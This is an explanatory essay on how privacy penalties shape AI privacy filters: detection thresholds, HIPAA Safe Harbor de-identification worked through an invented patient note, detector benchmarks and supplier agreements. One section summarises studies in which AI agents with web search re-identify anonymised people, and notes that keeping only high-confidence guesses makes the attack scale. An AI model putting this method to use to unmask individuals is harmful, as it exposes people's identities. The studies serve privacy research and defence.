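# How privacy liability shapes the safeguards on deployed AI systems

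## Privacy penalties and the settings of an AI safeguard

Organisations that deploy an AI model, whether in a hospital, a bank or a public chatbot, rarely connect people to it directly. They add safeguards, known in the industry as guardrails, that block, mask, log, limit or review the model's inputs and outputs. Privacy law affects these safeguards because people type names, diagnoses and account numbers into AI systems, and an organisation that mishandles such data can owe fines to a regulator, compensation to the people concerned, or both.

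The organisation that deploys a model (the deployer) chooses the settings of its safeguards. A filter can harm a patient by exposing their name, but it can also harm them by removing a relevant detail from a question and spoiling an answer they needed. Privacy penalties apply almost entirely to exposure, so a deployer who considers only the penalties may choose a setting quite different from the one that would harm people least.

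### What a deployer can set

The filter's usual settings are the types of data it looks for, the detection threshold (the score at which it treats text as personal data), what it does on a match, and where in the exchange it runs. The other usual settings are what the logs keep and for how long, which features of the assistant are on, the region in which processing takes place, and whether users must show their age. LiteLLM's *PII, PHI Masking* shows how several of these fit into a short configuration file. LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that passes requests from an organisation's software to AI models. Its filter uses Presidio, Microsoft's detector of personal data.

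In an invented prompt, a clerk at a clinic types, "Maria Keller (maria.keller@example.com, card 4111-1111-1111-1111) says the inhaler from 3 March isn't helping and that we charged her twice. Draft a reply."

Some choices take effect before any filtering. The clinic has decided whether clerks may use the assistant and whether the assistant may search the web, remember earlier conversations or open patient files. The clinic's contract sets the region where the supplier's servers process the text. An age check has no effect here because only staff log in, but on a public chatbot it could stop a user from writing anything.

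Suppose the clinic has set the filter to catch names, email addresses and card numbers. The date and the medically revealing mention of the inhaler then pass through at any threshold. Suppose also that Presidio scores the card number at 0.95, the email address at 0.65 and the name at 0.60. One of LiteLLM's sample configurations keeps card matches that score at least 0.8, email matches that score at least 0.6 and all other matches that score at least 0.7. With those thresholds, the filter catches the card number and email address but misses Maria Keller's name, which goes to the supplier. If the clinic had set no thresholds, LiteLLM would have acted on every match Presidio returned, including the name.

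When the filter finds a match, it can mask the data or block the request. Masking replaces the card number with a placeholder that names the type of data. Blocking rejects the whole request and returns an error, so the clerk gets no draft until she retypes the request. Another setting restores the original values in the model's answer, which would let a letter addressed to a placeholder reach the clerk with the right name on it.

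The clinic also chooses whether to scan the prompt, the answer or both. One mode masks sensitive data only in the clinic's logs, so the AI supplier still receives the entire prompt, including any card number. Retention periods determine how long each copy is kept.

Filters also remove information they should keep. The Privacy Filter, a small open model that OpenAI (2026) released in April, looks for eight types of data, including private dates and account numbers. In a business email that OpenAI published as an example with the model, the filter removes a project file number as an account number. It also removes a product launch date as a private date, although the email was written partly to confirm that date.

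These settings can be based directly on legal categories. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail system at IBM in which detectors run in parallel and report what they find to a policy manager. The policy manager then applies a template for the jurisdiction, such as one built on the definitions in European or Californian privacy law, and lets the text through, masks part of it or blocks it. The same sentence can therefore be treated differently in different jurisdictions without any change to the detectors.

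Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, doubt that filters address much of the legal risk. Misleading advice or a discriminatory decision can create liability without containing any forbidden words, and an organisation that relies on filters alone may just be "managing appearances". All three work for a company that sells AI governance, so they have a commercial interest in the gap they describe, but the log-only mode above shows that the gap exists.

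### Who can penalise whom

The main privacy statute in US health care is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). It binds care providers, insurers, clearing houses and the contractors that handle patient data for them, who can include AI suppliers. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026) sets four tiers of penalty. A violation that the organisation could not reasonably have known about costs between $145 and $73,011. The minimum rises to $1,461 for violations with reasonable cause, and to $14,602 for wilful neglect that the organisation corrects within 30 days. Uncorrected wilful neglect costs between $73,011 and $2,190,294.

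These sums remain current at the end of 2026. Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told federal agencies to keep penalties at 2025 levels because a government shutdown had left them without the October 2025 price data needed for the yearly adjustment. The regulation sets the yearly cap at $2,190,294 in every tier, but in 2019 the department announced that it would use its discretion to apply lower yearly caps to the three milder tiers.

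The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers controllers, who decide why and how to process personal data, and processors, who handle it on their behalf. National regulators known as supervisory authorities enforce it. The higher of its two maximum fines is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is more. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, this maximum applies to breaches of the basic principles of processing, people's rights over their data and the rules on transfers out of the EU, and to defying a regulator's order. The maximum is half as large for breaches of the rules on security, data protection by design and children's consent. The percentage matters most for large groups because, as Duke University's *Matrix GDPR* (2021) explains, a breach in one business unit can bring the whole group's turnover into the calculation.

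People can also act for themselves under the GDPR. Article 82 lets anyone who has suffered material or non-material damage claim compensation from the controller or the processor. Article 77, reproduced in *Chapter VIII* on the site of Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, lets them complain to a supervisory authority, in particular where they live or work or where the breach took place. Reform is under way but has not changed the law yet. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October. The Council wants to keep the existing definition of personal data. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations between the EU institutions come next.

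No single regime governs financial data in the United States. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act requires financial institutions to protect customer data and limits how they share it, and several agencies enforce it, each for its own part of the industry. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) covers many firms that are not banks. eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* lists a maximum penalty of $53,088 under section 5(l) of the FTC Act, and National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) confirms that this amount applies per violation. Section 5(l) punishes breaches of an FTC order, so a firm's first lapse in data security does not usually bring that penalty.

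The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces the Act's privacy provisions against larger banks and some other lenders. CustomsMobile's *Adjustment of civil penalty amounts*, a private copy of the regulation from May 2025, lists the CFPB's three penalty tiers, which Vought's freeze keeps in place. Broker-dealers and investment advisers answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission under a separate rule, Regulation S-P. Card numbers fall under PCI DSS, a security standard that the card companies impose by contract.

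| Regime | Who is liable | To whom | Maximum penalty | Can individuals sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Care providers, insurers, clearing houses and their contractors | Department of Health and Human Services | $73,011 per violation; $2,190,294 for uncorrected wilful neglect, and per year for identical violations | No |
| GDPR | Controllers and processors | Supervisory authorities; people who suffer damage | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover; €10 million or 2% for lesser duties; compensation on top | Yes |
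| Gramm-Leach-Bliley (FTC) | Many non-bank financial firms | FTC | $53,088 per violation of an order | No |
| Gramm-Leach-Bliley privacy provisions (CFPB) | Larger banks, some other lenders | CFPB | $7,217 a day; $36,083 if reckless; $1,443,275 if knowing | No |
| PCI DSS | Merchants and payment processors | Card companies and banks, by contract | Set by contract | No |

A "no" in the last column means that an American patient whose name leaks has no claim under HIPAA itself, though people sometimes sue under state law over the same event. A European patient can claim under the GDPR.

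None of these regimes sets a penalty for masking a word that was not personal data. If a hospital's filter removed a detail and this led a doctor to the wrong dose, the hospital might face a malpractice suit, but the claimant would first have to discover that the filter contributed. Under HIPAA, the penalty for missing personal data depends heavily on how careful the organisation was. Evidence of diligence can lower the minimum penalty from $14,602 to $145 even if the filter catches no more names, which gives a deployer a reason to buy a filter and document it whether or not it works well. OpenAI warns against using its Privacy Filter this way and says the filter does not guarantee compliance.

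### From penalty to threshold

How a penalty should move a detection threshold is a short piece of arithmetic. Let q be the probability that a piece of text is personal data. Let cFN be the cost of a missed identifier (a false negative) and cFP the cost of a wrongly masked word (a false positive). Leaving the text alone costs q × cFN on average, because the damage occurs only if the text really was personal. Masking it costs (1 − q) × cFP, because masking does damage only if the text was harmless. Masking pays when

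(1 − q) × cFP ≤ q × cFN

and, after rearranging, when

q ≥ cFP / (cFP + cFN).

The right-hand side is the threshold. Everything depends on whose costs go into it. The numbers below are invented.

| Whose costs | Missed identifier | Wrongly masked word | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people affected | 20 | 5 | 0.20 |
| A firm facing a penalty of 95 that bears the full masking cost | 95 | 5 | 0.05 |
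| The same firm, bearing only 1 of the masking cost | 95 | 1 | about 0.01 |
| A firm under weak enforcement that bears the full masking cost | 1.25 | 5 | 0.80 |

Liability can push the setting too far in either direction. If a word has a 12% chance of being personal data, the average loss to the people affected is 0.88 × 5 = 4.4 if it is masked and 0.12 × 20 = 2.4 if it is left in. They would be better off with the word left in, but the firm with a threshold of 0.05 masks it. The weakly policed firm makes the opposite mistake when it leaves in a word that has a 50% chance of being somebody's name. The average loss to people is then 10, compared with 2.5 if the word were masked. A penalty of 95 falls to an expected penalty of 1.25 if the regulator catches about one miss in 76.

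A penalty equal to the harm from a leak produces the right threshold only if the firm also bears the whole cost of wrong masking. A firm that bears only 1 of the 5 would respond to an expected penalty of 20 with a threshold of 1/21, or just under 0.05. Because only the ratio of the two costs matters, the expected penalty would have to be 4, a fifth of the actual harm, to bring that firm to 0.20. To pick the right penalty, a regulator must know both the harm from a leak and the firm's share of the cost of wrong masking.

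The rule assumes that q is a real probability, but filter scores often are not. If LiteLLM's sample threshold of 0.8 for card numbers were a probability, it would imply that wrongly masking a number does four times as much damage as leaking a card number. Few people would defend that ratio. More likely, the score measures confidence on its own scale, and whoever wrote the sample probably set the threshold without calculating the ratio.

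OpenAI's Privacy Filter scores whole sequences of labels instead of applying a simple cut-off. It has six adjustable biases, for example towards starting a masked stretch or continuing one, and setting them to favour masking has much the same effect as lowering a threshold. With the settings OpenAI used for its published results on a synthetic test set, the filter caught 98.04% of the identifiers, and 94.04% of what it masked was correct. That is about 20 misses and 62 wrong maskings per thousand identifiers, though the wrong maskings fell to about 33 after OpenAI corrected errors in the test's labels. These settings favour masking, which makes sense if a miss does more harm than a wrong masking, but the figures can't show whose losses OpenAI had in mind.

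The assumption that every word either is or is not personal data is more awkward, because sensitivity can depend on context. A phone number in a medical record is a different disclosure from the same number in a public directory. For *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) labelled 200 documents by hand and asked 85 people to redact text from them. Participants agreed with the labels on 89.4% of the text marked as always sensitive and 94.1% of the text marked as safe, but on only 47.7% of the text whose sensitivity depended on context. Statutory lists, such as HIPAA's eighteen identifiers, give a deployer something definite to filter for, but that is different from filtering for what would hurt the person if it got out.

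In the same study, OpenAI's filter scored 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the best AI models with tools averaged 0.71. OpenAI measured its 98% on a different scale, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a deployer who relied on the 98% to predict performance on real documents would be taking a risk.

### What strictness costs

How much an AI model's answer suffers when a safeguard masks the wrong details varies widely with the task. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, took 384 prompts that each contained five sensitive statements and removed the statements one at a time. An AI model answered each version, and a second model scored the answers. When the user wanted a concrete task done, removing details about family and other relationships lowered the score by 14.25 points, while removing health details raised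 it by 0.19. Removing financial details from plain requests for information raised the score by 0.56. When the user wanted a personal conversation, removing health details lowered it by 5.78. The points are on the scoring model's own scale and don't measure harm, but the pattern suggests that no single list of details to remove would suit every task.

Cruder comparisons also find that answers are worse when placeholders replace sensitive details in the prompt. In *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a judging model compared answers to original prompts with answers to prompts containing placeholders. It preferred the answer to the original in 78% of 50 cases with personal data and 80% of 50 cases with passwords and similar secrets. A judge from another model family did so in 75% of a smaller set of 20 cases. The models on both sides were small, and nobody asked the people who might write such prompts which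 answers they preferred.

Part of the usefulness lost to masking comes from the placeholder. *SurrogateShield* (2026) replaces each identifier with a realistic invented one of the same type, then restores the original in the answer. On 1,124 queries, this kept answers more useful than placeholders did and made the hidden values harder for an attacker to recover. Liu and colleagues found that when a task depended on a health fact, substituting an invented fact did worse than leaving a gap, by 14.04 points. The findings are compatible because a false diagnosis changes the advice, while a false surname does no harm to a letter. A deployer who adds substitution to masking and blocking can therefore sometimes get both more privacy and better answers.

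A better detector can do the same. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to decide whether to keep, remove or replace each statement. When they set it to favour usefulness, training raised the share of answers at least as good as the original from 75.5% to 86.8%. When they set it to favour privacy, training cut the share of sensitive statements that got through from 52.6% to 40.5%, which is still high for that setting. The threshold rule takes the filter as given, but a heavy penalty might also persuade a firm to pay for a better one.

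In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, which covers guardrails in general rather than privacy filters, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) argue that more security always reduces usability or usefulness. Their clearest evidence comes from giving one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, progressively more demanding instructions for judging prompts. When it had to reason through each case, its score rose from 0.925 to 0.983 on a set of attacks but fell from 0.963 to 0.821 on harmless prompts that look harmful, and it took about three times as long.

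GPT-4o's score on the same attacks rose less than half as much, from 0.940 to 0.964, but its score on the harmless prompts fell only about a seventh as much, from 0.975 to 0.956. The authors' company sells a guardrail that did well on both counts, which seems to conflict with the paper's title. The models tested are also old now. The results support a weaker claim, that stricter filtering often makes a system less useful, by an amount that depends on the system.

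### Tracing a setting to a liability

A strict filter in a hospital is not enough to show that HIPAA caused the strictness, because the hospital may have kept the supplier's default or worried more about bad press than about the regulator. Showing that liability determined a safeguard's settings, and judging the result, requires four findings.

1. What the law requires. Often it demands reasonable protection and leaves the threshold, the action and the retention period open, so a deployer who blames the law for a precise setting may be describing its lawyers' caution.
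2. What the deployer set. A configuration file, a contract term or the observable behaviour of the product counts for more here than a policy statement.
3. What shows that liability caused it. A setting that changes after a fine, an order or a lawsuit is good evidence, and so is one product that behaves differently on two sides of a legal border. A deployer's remark that it acted "for compliance" is weak evidence, because that is also a convenient thing to say about a decision to save money.
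4. Which harms the setting reduces, ignores or creates. The count has to include people who lose an answer or a service as well as people whose data might leak.

IBM's policy templates do fairly well on the third of these. The detectors stay the same while the action changes with the jurisdiction, so the law must explain some of the variation in the action. However, DeLuca and colleagues do not show that the size of any penalty changed a threshold. They report that, in a public project, 8.25% of more than 1,200 submissions had confirmed violations, but this figure does not measure the burden on people whose harmless text the filter blocked.

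## Removing patient identifiers from text

HIPAA restricts what a hospital may do with health information that identifies a patient. If the hospital de-identifies a text by one of two methods in the regulation, those restrictions no longer apply, and it can send the text to an AI supplier without the contract that HIPAA otherwise requires. A hospital therefore has a strong reason to build its filter for removing identifiers around the legal definition of de-identified information, even where that definition poorly reflects the risk to patients.

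### Two routes to de-identified data

Under the Safe Harbor method, the hospital removes eighteen kinds of identifier relating to the patient or the patient's relatives, employers and household. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient, alone or in combination with other information. Under the other method, Expert Determination, someone with suitable statistical experience concludes that the risk of a recipient identifying anyone is very small, and documents the analysis. The regulation gives no figure for "very small".

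The table groups the eighteen identifiers by what a text filter has to do about them.

| Safe Harbor identifiers | What a text filter does |
|---|---|
| Names | Recognises and masks them |
| Places smaller than a state, including postcodes | Masks them, but may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover |
| Dates relating to the patient, and ages over 89 | Masks the day and month, may keep the year unless it reveals an age over 89, and changes any age over 89 to "90 or older" |
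| Phone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses, IP addresses | Matches their patterns |
| Social Security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers | Matches their patterns |
| Vehicle identifiers, device identifiers | Matches their patterns |
| Biometric identifiers, full-face photographs | Needs other tools |
| Any other unique number, characteristic or code | Has no fixed pattern to match |

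Most of the regulation translates easily into code. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) describes an open-source toolkit whose rules leave ages under 90 alone, along with any year, time or weekday that stands by itself. The toolkit masks "aged 90" but not "aged 89", a cutoff that very likely comes from the regulation. Burkin chose the other settings by testing them on sample notes, so although the law explains what the filter looks for, the size of the possible fine does not explain how sensitive it is.

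The last row of the table is harder to code. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, interpret it as covering details that only insiders recognise, such as a hospital's abbreviation, the name of one of its buildings or an operating-room code. A programmer working from the list alone would not know these exist.

### One note, step by step

Suppose a hospital wants an AI model to turn this invented discharge note into a care plan:

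> Harold Voss, 91, record 5520918, ZIP 04609. Admitted to Acadia Ridge Hospital on 3 March 2026 after a fall; discharged 9 March. Parkinson's disease, alkaptonuria. Retired lighthouse keeper. Continue levodopa. No haloperidol.

The filter begins with patterns, which describe the shape of a piece of text. One pattern matches a number followed by a month, and another matches seven digits after the word "record". Patterns are fast and easy to check, but they fail when the format changes. *PRvL* (Garza, Kotal and colleagues, 2025) notes that a pattern for American phone numbers fails on British ones. Patterns can also get the type wrong. In a sample log that LiteLLM publishes, the filter labels a seven-digit number after the words "Zip code" as a US driving licence. The number is hidden either way, but a rule that keeps the first three digits of a zip code would not be applied to it.

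Names have no fixed format, so the filter passes the text to a name recogniser, a model trained on labelled examples to identify the names of people, places and organisations. It has to use the surrounding words, because "Jordan" can be a patient or a country. In this note it labels "Harold Voss" as a person and "Acadia Ridge Hospital" as an organisation. It may also label "Parkinson's" as a person, since the disease is named after the doctor who described it.

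Each match comes with a confidence score. If the recogniser gives "Harold Voss" 0.95 and the disease name "Parkinson's" 0.75, a filter with a threshold of 0.7 masks both. Raising the threshold to 0.8 leaves "Parkinson's" in the text, but also leaves in every real surname that scores 0.75. Some systems run several detectors at once and mask whatever any of them finds. Burkin's system does this, and returns nothing if one detector crashes, so that nobody mistakes a software fault for a note without identifiers.

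Finally, the filter applies the legal exceptions and inserts placeholders. If everything works, the result is:

> [NAME], 90 or older, record [NUMBER], ZIP 046. Admitted to [HOSPITAL] in 2026 after a fall; discharged 2026. Parkinson's disease, alkaptonuria. Retired lighthouse keeper. Continue levodopa. No haloperidol.

Even this correct version has lost something useful, because nobody can tell any more that Voss stayed for six days.

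With the lower threshold, the filter masks "Parkinson's" as a name, and the diagnosis becomes "[NAME] disease, alkaptonuria". Haloperidol, an antipsychotic, can make Parkinson's much worse, but the note no longer gives that reason for avoiding it. A model writing the care plan might drop the warning or fail to extend it to similar drugs. A doctor could guess the disease from the levodopa if the filter left that word in. Palacios and colleagues found that a general-purpose name recogniser also labelled medications, diagnoses and parts of the body. Combined with pattern matching, it wrongly masked text 7,832 times in 100 notes.

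In the correct version, the filter has removed every specific item on the list, but Voss is still identifiable. Alkaptonuria, a metabolic disorder, affects perhaps one person in 250,000, so the expected number of cases in an area of 100,000 people is 0.4, even before considering age or occupation. A neighbour would recognise a retired lighthouse keeper over 90 at once, and so might a stranger who found an old profile of him in the local paper.

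The actual-knowledge condition covers details that could identify a patient but are not among the listed identifiers. Guidance issued by the Department of Health and Human Services in 2012 gives the example of a patient whose record lists his occupation as former president of the state university, and says that removing the listed identifiers would not be enough. But the guidance also says that a hospital does not have actual knowledge merely because it has heard of studies in which researchers identified people. An automatic filter weakens the condition further, because it can process thousands of notes without any employee reading the identifying details.

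### What detectors catch

Tests of these tools usually report recall, the share of identifiers the tool finds, and precision, the share of masked items that are identifiers. Burkin compared his toolkit with five others on 1,307 nursing notes and 494 discharge summaries from a Boston hospital, with invented identifiers in place of the real ones. The toolkit combines pattern matching with an AI model that runs on a single graphics card inside the hospital. Its cautious setting adds a name recogniser trained on clinical notes.

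| Tool | Nursing notes: recall / precision | Discharge summaries: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|
| Burkin's toolkit, cautious setting | 98.9% / 54.3% | 95.3% / 95.9% |
| Burkin's toolkit, lighter setting | 96.5% / 83.2% | 94.0% / 99.3% |
| Stanford/Penn de-identifier | 96.1% / 63.6% | 73.8% / 98.3% |
| Philter | 91.5% / 6.7% | 99.4% / 72.5% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 32.9% / 59.2% | 28.8% / 96.4% |

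OpenAI's filter caught 98% of identifiers in OpenAI's own synthetic test, but about a third in Burkin's test on hospital notes. The comparison is a little unfair because Burkin used the default settings and OpenAI did not build the filter for hospital notes.

Burkin built both the winning toolkit and the discharge-summary test, and he settled on the final comparison after seeing earlier results. The test's construction strongly affects the Stanford/Penn tool's results. That tool found over 99% of the identifiers whose context showed what they were, such as a surname after "Dr", but only 40.7% of the names that Burkin had inserted where his rules could not tell what the original was. The cautious setting of Burkin's toolkit found 89.2% of these inserted names, which made up 44% of all identifiers in the summaries.

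The cautious setting had a recall of 95.3%. Discharge summaries in this set contain about 59 identifiers each, so it missed almost three per summary. Safe Harbor makes no allowance for a small percentage of misses.

Palacios and colleagues tested eight AI models and several older tools on 100 notes about children with cancer, in which annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 88.3%. Stanford's TiDE, a tool built to remove identifiers, had a recall of 75.9%, although the researchers had switched off the list of known patient details it normally uses.

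Because 72% of the identifiers were dates, these totals mostly reflect performance on dates. TiDE found every medical record number but only 65.0% of geographic details, 47.9% of phone numbers and 15.7% of miscellaneous identifiers. The four best AI models found more of the miscellaneous identifiers, 50% to 78%, but still left many in the text.

Of the 211 identifiers that Sonnet missed in one run, 61 were local details, such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital. When the researchers named these categories in the instructions, the number fell to 13, but precision dropped from 88.1% to 80.7%. Adding examples of what to leave alone raised precision to 82.9%. The researchers wrote the new instructions after studying errors in the same notes, so the gain will probably be smaller at another hospital.

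A model's measured recall depends on which items the annotators label as identifiers. The models had masked 414 items that the annotators had not marked. An expert reviewed 49 of them, all from the ten notes with the largest disagreements, and concluded that every one was a real identifier. After the researchers corrected the labels in those ten notes, Sonnet's recall with the original instructions fell from 97.2% to 84.7%, because the original labels had missed some of the same identifiers that Sonnet missed.

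Asking a model to check the result has not worked well so far. When Burkin had the same model review its own findings, it rejected so many real identifiers that recall fell by 24.6 points, while precision rose by only 3.3. Palacios and colleagues tried 14 arrangements with several passes or several models, and none scored higher overall than a single pass with good instructions.

### What wrong masking costs

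On the nursing notes, Burkin's cautious setting missed 10 identifiers and the lighter one missed 31. Based on their precision, the cautious setting made roughly 740 wrong maskings and the lighter one about 170. The cautious setting therefore made about 27 more wrong maskings for each extra identifier it caught.

The threshold rule favors that exchange only if a missed identifier does at least 27 times as much damage as a wrong masking. Under the invented figures used earlier, the people affected would lose 20 from a missed identifier and 5 from a wrong masking, so they would prefer the lighter setting. The firm would choose the cautious setting because it faced a penalty of 95 for a missed identifier and bore only 1 of the loss from a wrong masking.

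The real trade-off depends on which words the filter removes. Even the cautious setting removed only 0.57% of the ordinary text in the nursing notes, but that loss is dangerous if it includes a dose. In *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025), a computer scientist and a physician reviewed 500 incorrect maskings from each of several tools. Between 14 and 89 of the 500 changed something clinically relevant in referral letters to rheumatologists, compared with 252 to 444 in discharge summaries. The 444 came from a tool called Deidentify, and physicians judged that 387 of those changes could affect diagnosis or treatment.

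At those rates, between one and 24 of the 27 wrong maskings would change the clinical meaning of a note. That range is too wide to show which of Burkin's settings is better for patients, and it comes from different tools and documents. It does suggest that a hospital should have clinicians read a sample of what its own filter removes before choosing a setting.

The figures for the referral letters are low partly for a legal reason. The Safe Harbor list does not necessarily cover doctors' names, but most tools mask them anyway. Aghakasiri and colleagues counted masked details of doctors and clinics as wrong maskings, and these made up between 180 and 328 of each 500. Presidio, the detector behind LiteLLM's filter, had a precision of 17% on the letters. When the researchers treated those details as identifiers in a subset of 100 letters, its precision was 38%.

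These reviews measured how much information was lost, but not the effects on patients or on later models' answers. *TIDE 2.0* (2026) cites some reassuring earlier research, in which programs that label words did no worse after training on text with realistic replacement identifiers. But realistic replacements preserve sentence structure, and a program can learn to label words even if the text doesn't show whether anyone has Parkinson's. Correct masking can also remove useful information. *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (2018) notes that three-digit ZIP codes can limit research in which location matters.

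Researchers who build these tools generally treat missing an identifier as a more serious error than masking too much. Palacios and colleagues made recall their main safety measure because a miss may violate someone's privacy, while excess masking "only degrades data utility". That priority is sensible for a research archive, where one spoiled note among thousands hardly matters, but less so for Voss, whose care plan depends on one note.

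### Identifying people from what remains

Several recent studies have asked AI models to name people from text without obvious identifiers. The highest success rates come from studies of people who are not patients. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews from public information about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, and removed names and other direct identifiers. They then told models to identify each person, usually with web searches. The five strongest set-ups named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of interviews. Three open models did so in 15% to 28% without searching.

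Wen and Li next took a sample of interviews that models had re-identified and masked the remaining names of people, places and organisations. At least one model still named the right person in 85.3% of the sample. Adding false but plausible details protected people better, cutting average accuracy by half, although some models dismissed the contradictions as transcription errors.

High-confidence answers from the six strongest set-ups with web search were right 89% to 97% of the time. An attacker can therefore keep these answers and discard the rest, which makes the attack practical on a large scale.

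The 85.3% figure is for people whom a model had already identified and who had left plenty of material online. Results from real interviews are lower. Wen and Li searched 1,250 anonymised interviews published by Anthropic and verified matches for 43 (3.4%), though they had no list of true identities to check against. Scientists were easier to identify because they described their projects. Wen and Li report that another team's automated method identified 9 of 33 scientists in the same collection. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a similar test in which a model removes the name and other unique identifiers from a profile, and agents then search the web for the person.

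*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI agents and an older technique could identify people in a well-known set of anonymous film ratings from Netflix. With the fewest clues, the agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for the older technique. Film ratings are very different from hospital notes, but the older technique also required someone with the skill to build it, and that requirement is disappearing.

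*Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct evidence about patients. The researchers used Philter to remove identifiers from 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at a New York hospital. They then trained a small language model to guess six facts from each cleaned note: sex, borough, year, month, type of insurance and whether the patient lived in a richer or poorer area. To simulate an attack, they looked up the guesses in a database of all the patients and picked one matching person at random. In its best configuration, the attack had a 0.34% chance of finding the right patient, about 37 times the best result from always guessing the most common answers.

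Some of the experiment's assumptions overstate the risk, and others understate it. Few attackers hold a complete patient database, but a real attacker would not pick at random from the matches, and the model was tiny by current standards. Jiang and colleagues argue that even perfect compliance with Safe Harbor would leave patients exposed. Their experiment does not quite test this, because Philter misses identifiers, as Burkin's results show, and the model may have used some of them as clues. Safe Harbor also permits a note to show the patient's sex and the year. Their strongest evidence is that the model could predict the patient's borough from the diagnosis alone, though only somewhat better than chance, scoring 58.6 on a scale where guessing scores 50.

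*DIRI*, an earlier study by Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024), found a much higher rate, matching 9% of notes to the right heart-failure patient in a hospital database after masking more than a fifth of the text. The researchers chose notes with many identifiers, which helped the attack. In one of their examples, the match relied on the patient's age, sex and city. Cities are on the Safe Harbor list of identifiers to remove, so this match shows a detector's mistake rather than a gap in the list.

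Two older results by the privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney come closer to Voss's situation. According to Palacios and colleagues, she uniquely matched 35 of 81 patients named in news stories to hospital records from Washington State that contained no names or addresses. The consultancy IntuitionLabs cites a second study in which she correctly named 25% of the participants in a data set that complied with Safe Harbor.

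The risk from a single cleaned note is probably small for most patients. It is much higher for people with an unusual condition, a distinctive job or newspaper coverage, and the list gives them no extra protection. An average such as 0.34% doesn't show this higher risk.

### The case for a fixed list

The 2018 survey gives the usual defence of Safe Harbor, which is that following a method set by law reduces a hospital's legal liability and the risk to its reputation. A small clinic can also follow the list without hiring a statistician. These advantages go mainly to the hospital or clinic, and they would exist even if the list did little for patients.

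Safe Harbor also offers less certainty than it appears to. If no filter finds every identifier, a hospital that relies on one can't be certain that its notes meet the standard. The risk of a penalty also doesn't always match the risk of identification. If a filter leaves "3 March" in Voss's note, the text fails Safe Harbor, although the date would help few people find him. The text will usually pass with "retired lighthouse keeper" left in, although that phrase nearly identifies him. A hospital that set its priorities by the risk of penalties would work hardest on the less harmful detail in this note.

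The argument based on ease of auditing is stronger. An auditor can read a sample of notes and count the missed phone numbers. Local abbreviations are harder to check, as the corrected labels in Texas showed, and testing whether someone could identify the patients is harder still. That test requires a simulated attacker, and the result can be 0.34% or 9% depending on the attacker's data, the choice of notes and the quality of the masking. A regulator could not easily fine anyone based on such a result.

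A common list also lets hospitals and researchers compare tools. Burkin could score six of them against the same notes because all six are designed to detect roughly the same things. The comparison is only rough, since a decision about doctors' names can double a tool's measured precision.

There is a good case for treating the list of identifiers as a minimum. An ordinary person would use names, phone numbers and record numbers to find a patient, so removing them stops the easiest searches. The evidence does not support treating the list as sufficient when the recipient can run an AI model with web search. The list also does not justify masking "Parkinson's". That error occurs because detectors mistake disease names for people's names, and because there is no privacy penalty for leaving it uncorrected.

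An expert could treat Voss's note differently. If the only recipient were a supplier that had agreed not to keep the text, she might leave the dates in, replace "alkaptonuria" with "rare metabolic disorder" and delete the mention of the lighthouse. The model would still receive the details of the six-day stay and the Parkinson's, but a stranger would have much less to search for. This approach takes time and judgement. She can't read every note that passes through a live assistant, so she would have to approve general rules and test them, and two experts might disagree about what to remove.

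It is unclear how often hospitals choose this route. *LLMs-in-the-Loop Part 2* (2024) describes Safe Harbor as the method that deep-learning studies use, but it gives no count, and researchers' practice would not show what hospitals do with the assistants their staff use every day.

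## Which AI features a hospital may switch on

A hospital needs a business associate agreement with an AI supplier before sending it notes that include patients' names. HIPAA requires this contract, which covers protected health information, meaning identifiable health data. AI suppliers limit the agreement to particular features, so it largely determines which parts of an assistant doctors and nurses can use with patients' data.

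### How the agreement divides liability

Sending a patient's record to a supplier without an agreement violates HIPAA even if nobody misuses it. With an agreement, the transfer can be lawful, and the supplier answers to the Department of Health and Human Services for its own handling of the data. Under a November 2024 version of its standard agreement, OpenAI must protect the data, use it only for permitted purposes, report breaches to the hospital and bind its subcontractors to the same restrictions. The hospital must keep patients' data inside the services the agreement covers and train its staff to do so.

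The agreement caps OpenAI's liability at $1 million or three times what the hospital paid over the previous year, whichever is more. Suppose a hospital pays $200,000 a year, and a fault at OpenAI costs the hospital $6 million in lawsuits and notices to patients. The hospital could recover at most $1 million under the agreement. There is no similar cap on what the hospital might owe OpenAI.

OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (2026), which forms part of the agreement, lists nine features that hospitals using the ordinary enterprise version of ChatGPT can disable, including memory and web search. If a hospital leaves one on and a HIPAA breach results, the hospital is "solely liable". An administrator can avoid this liability by switching the features off.

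### Four features in November 2026

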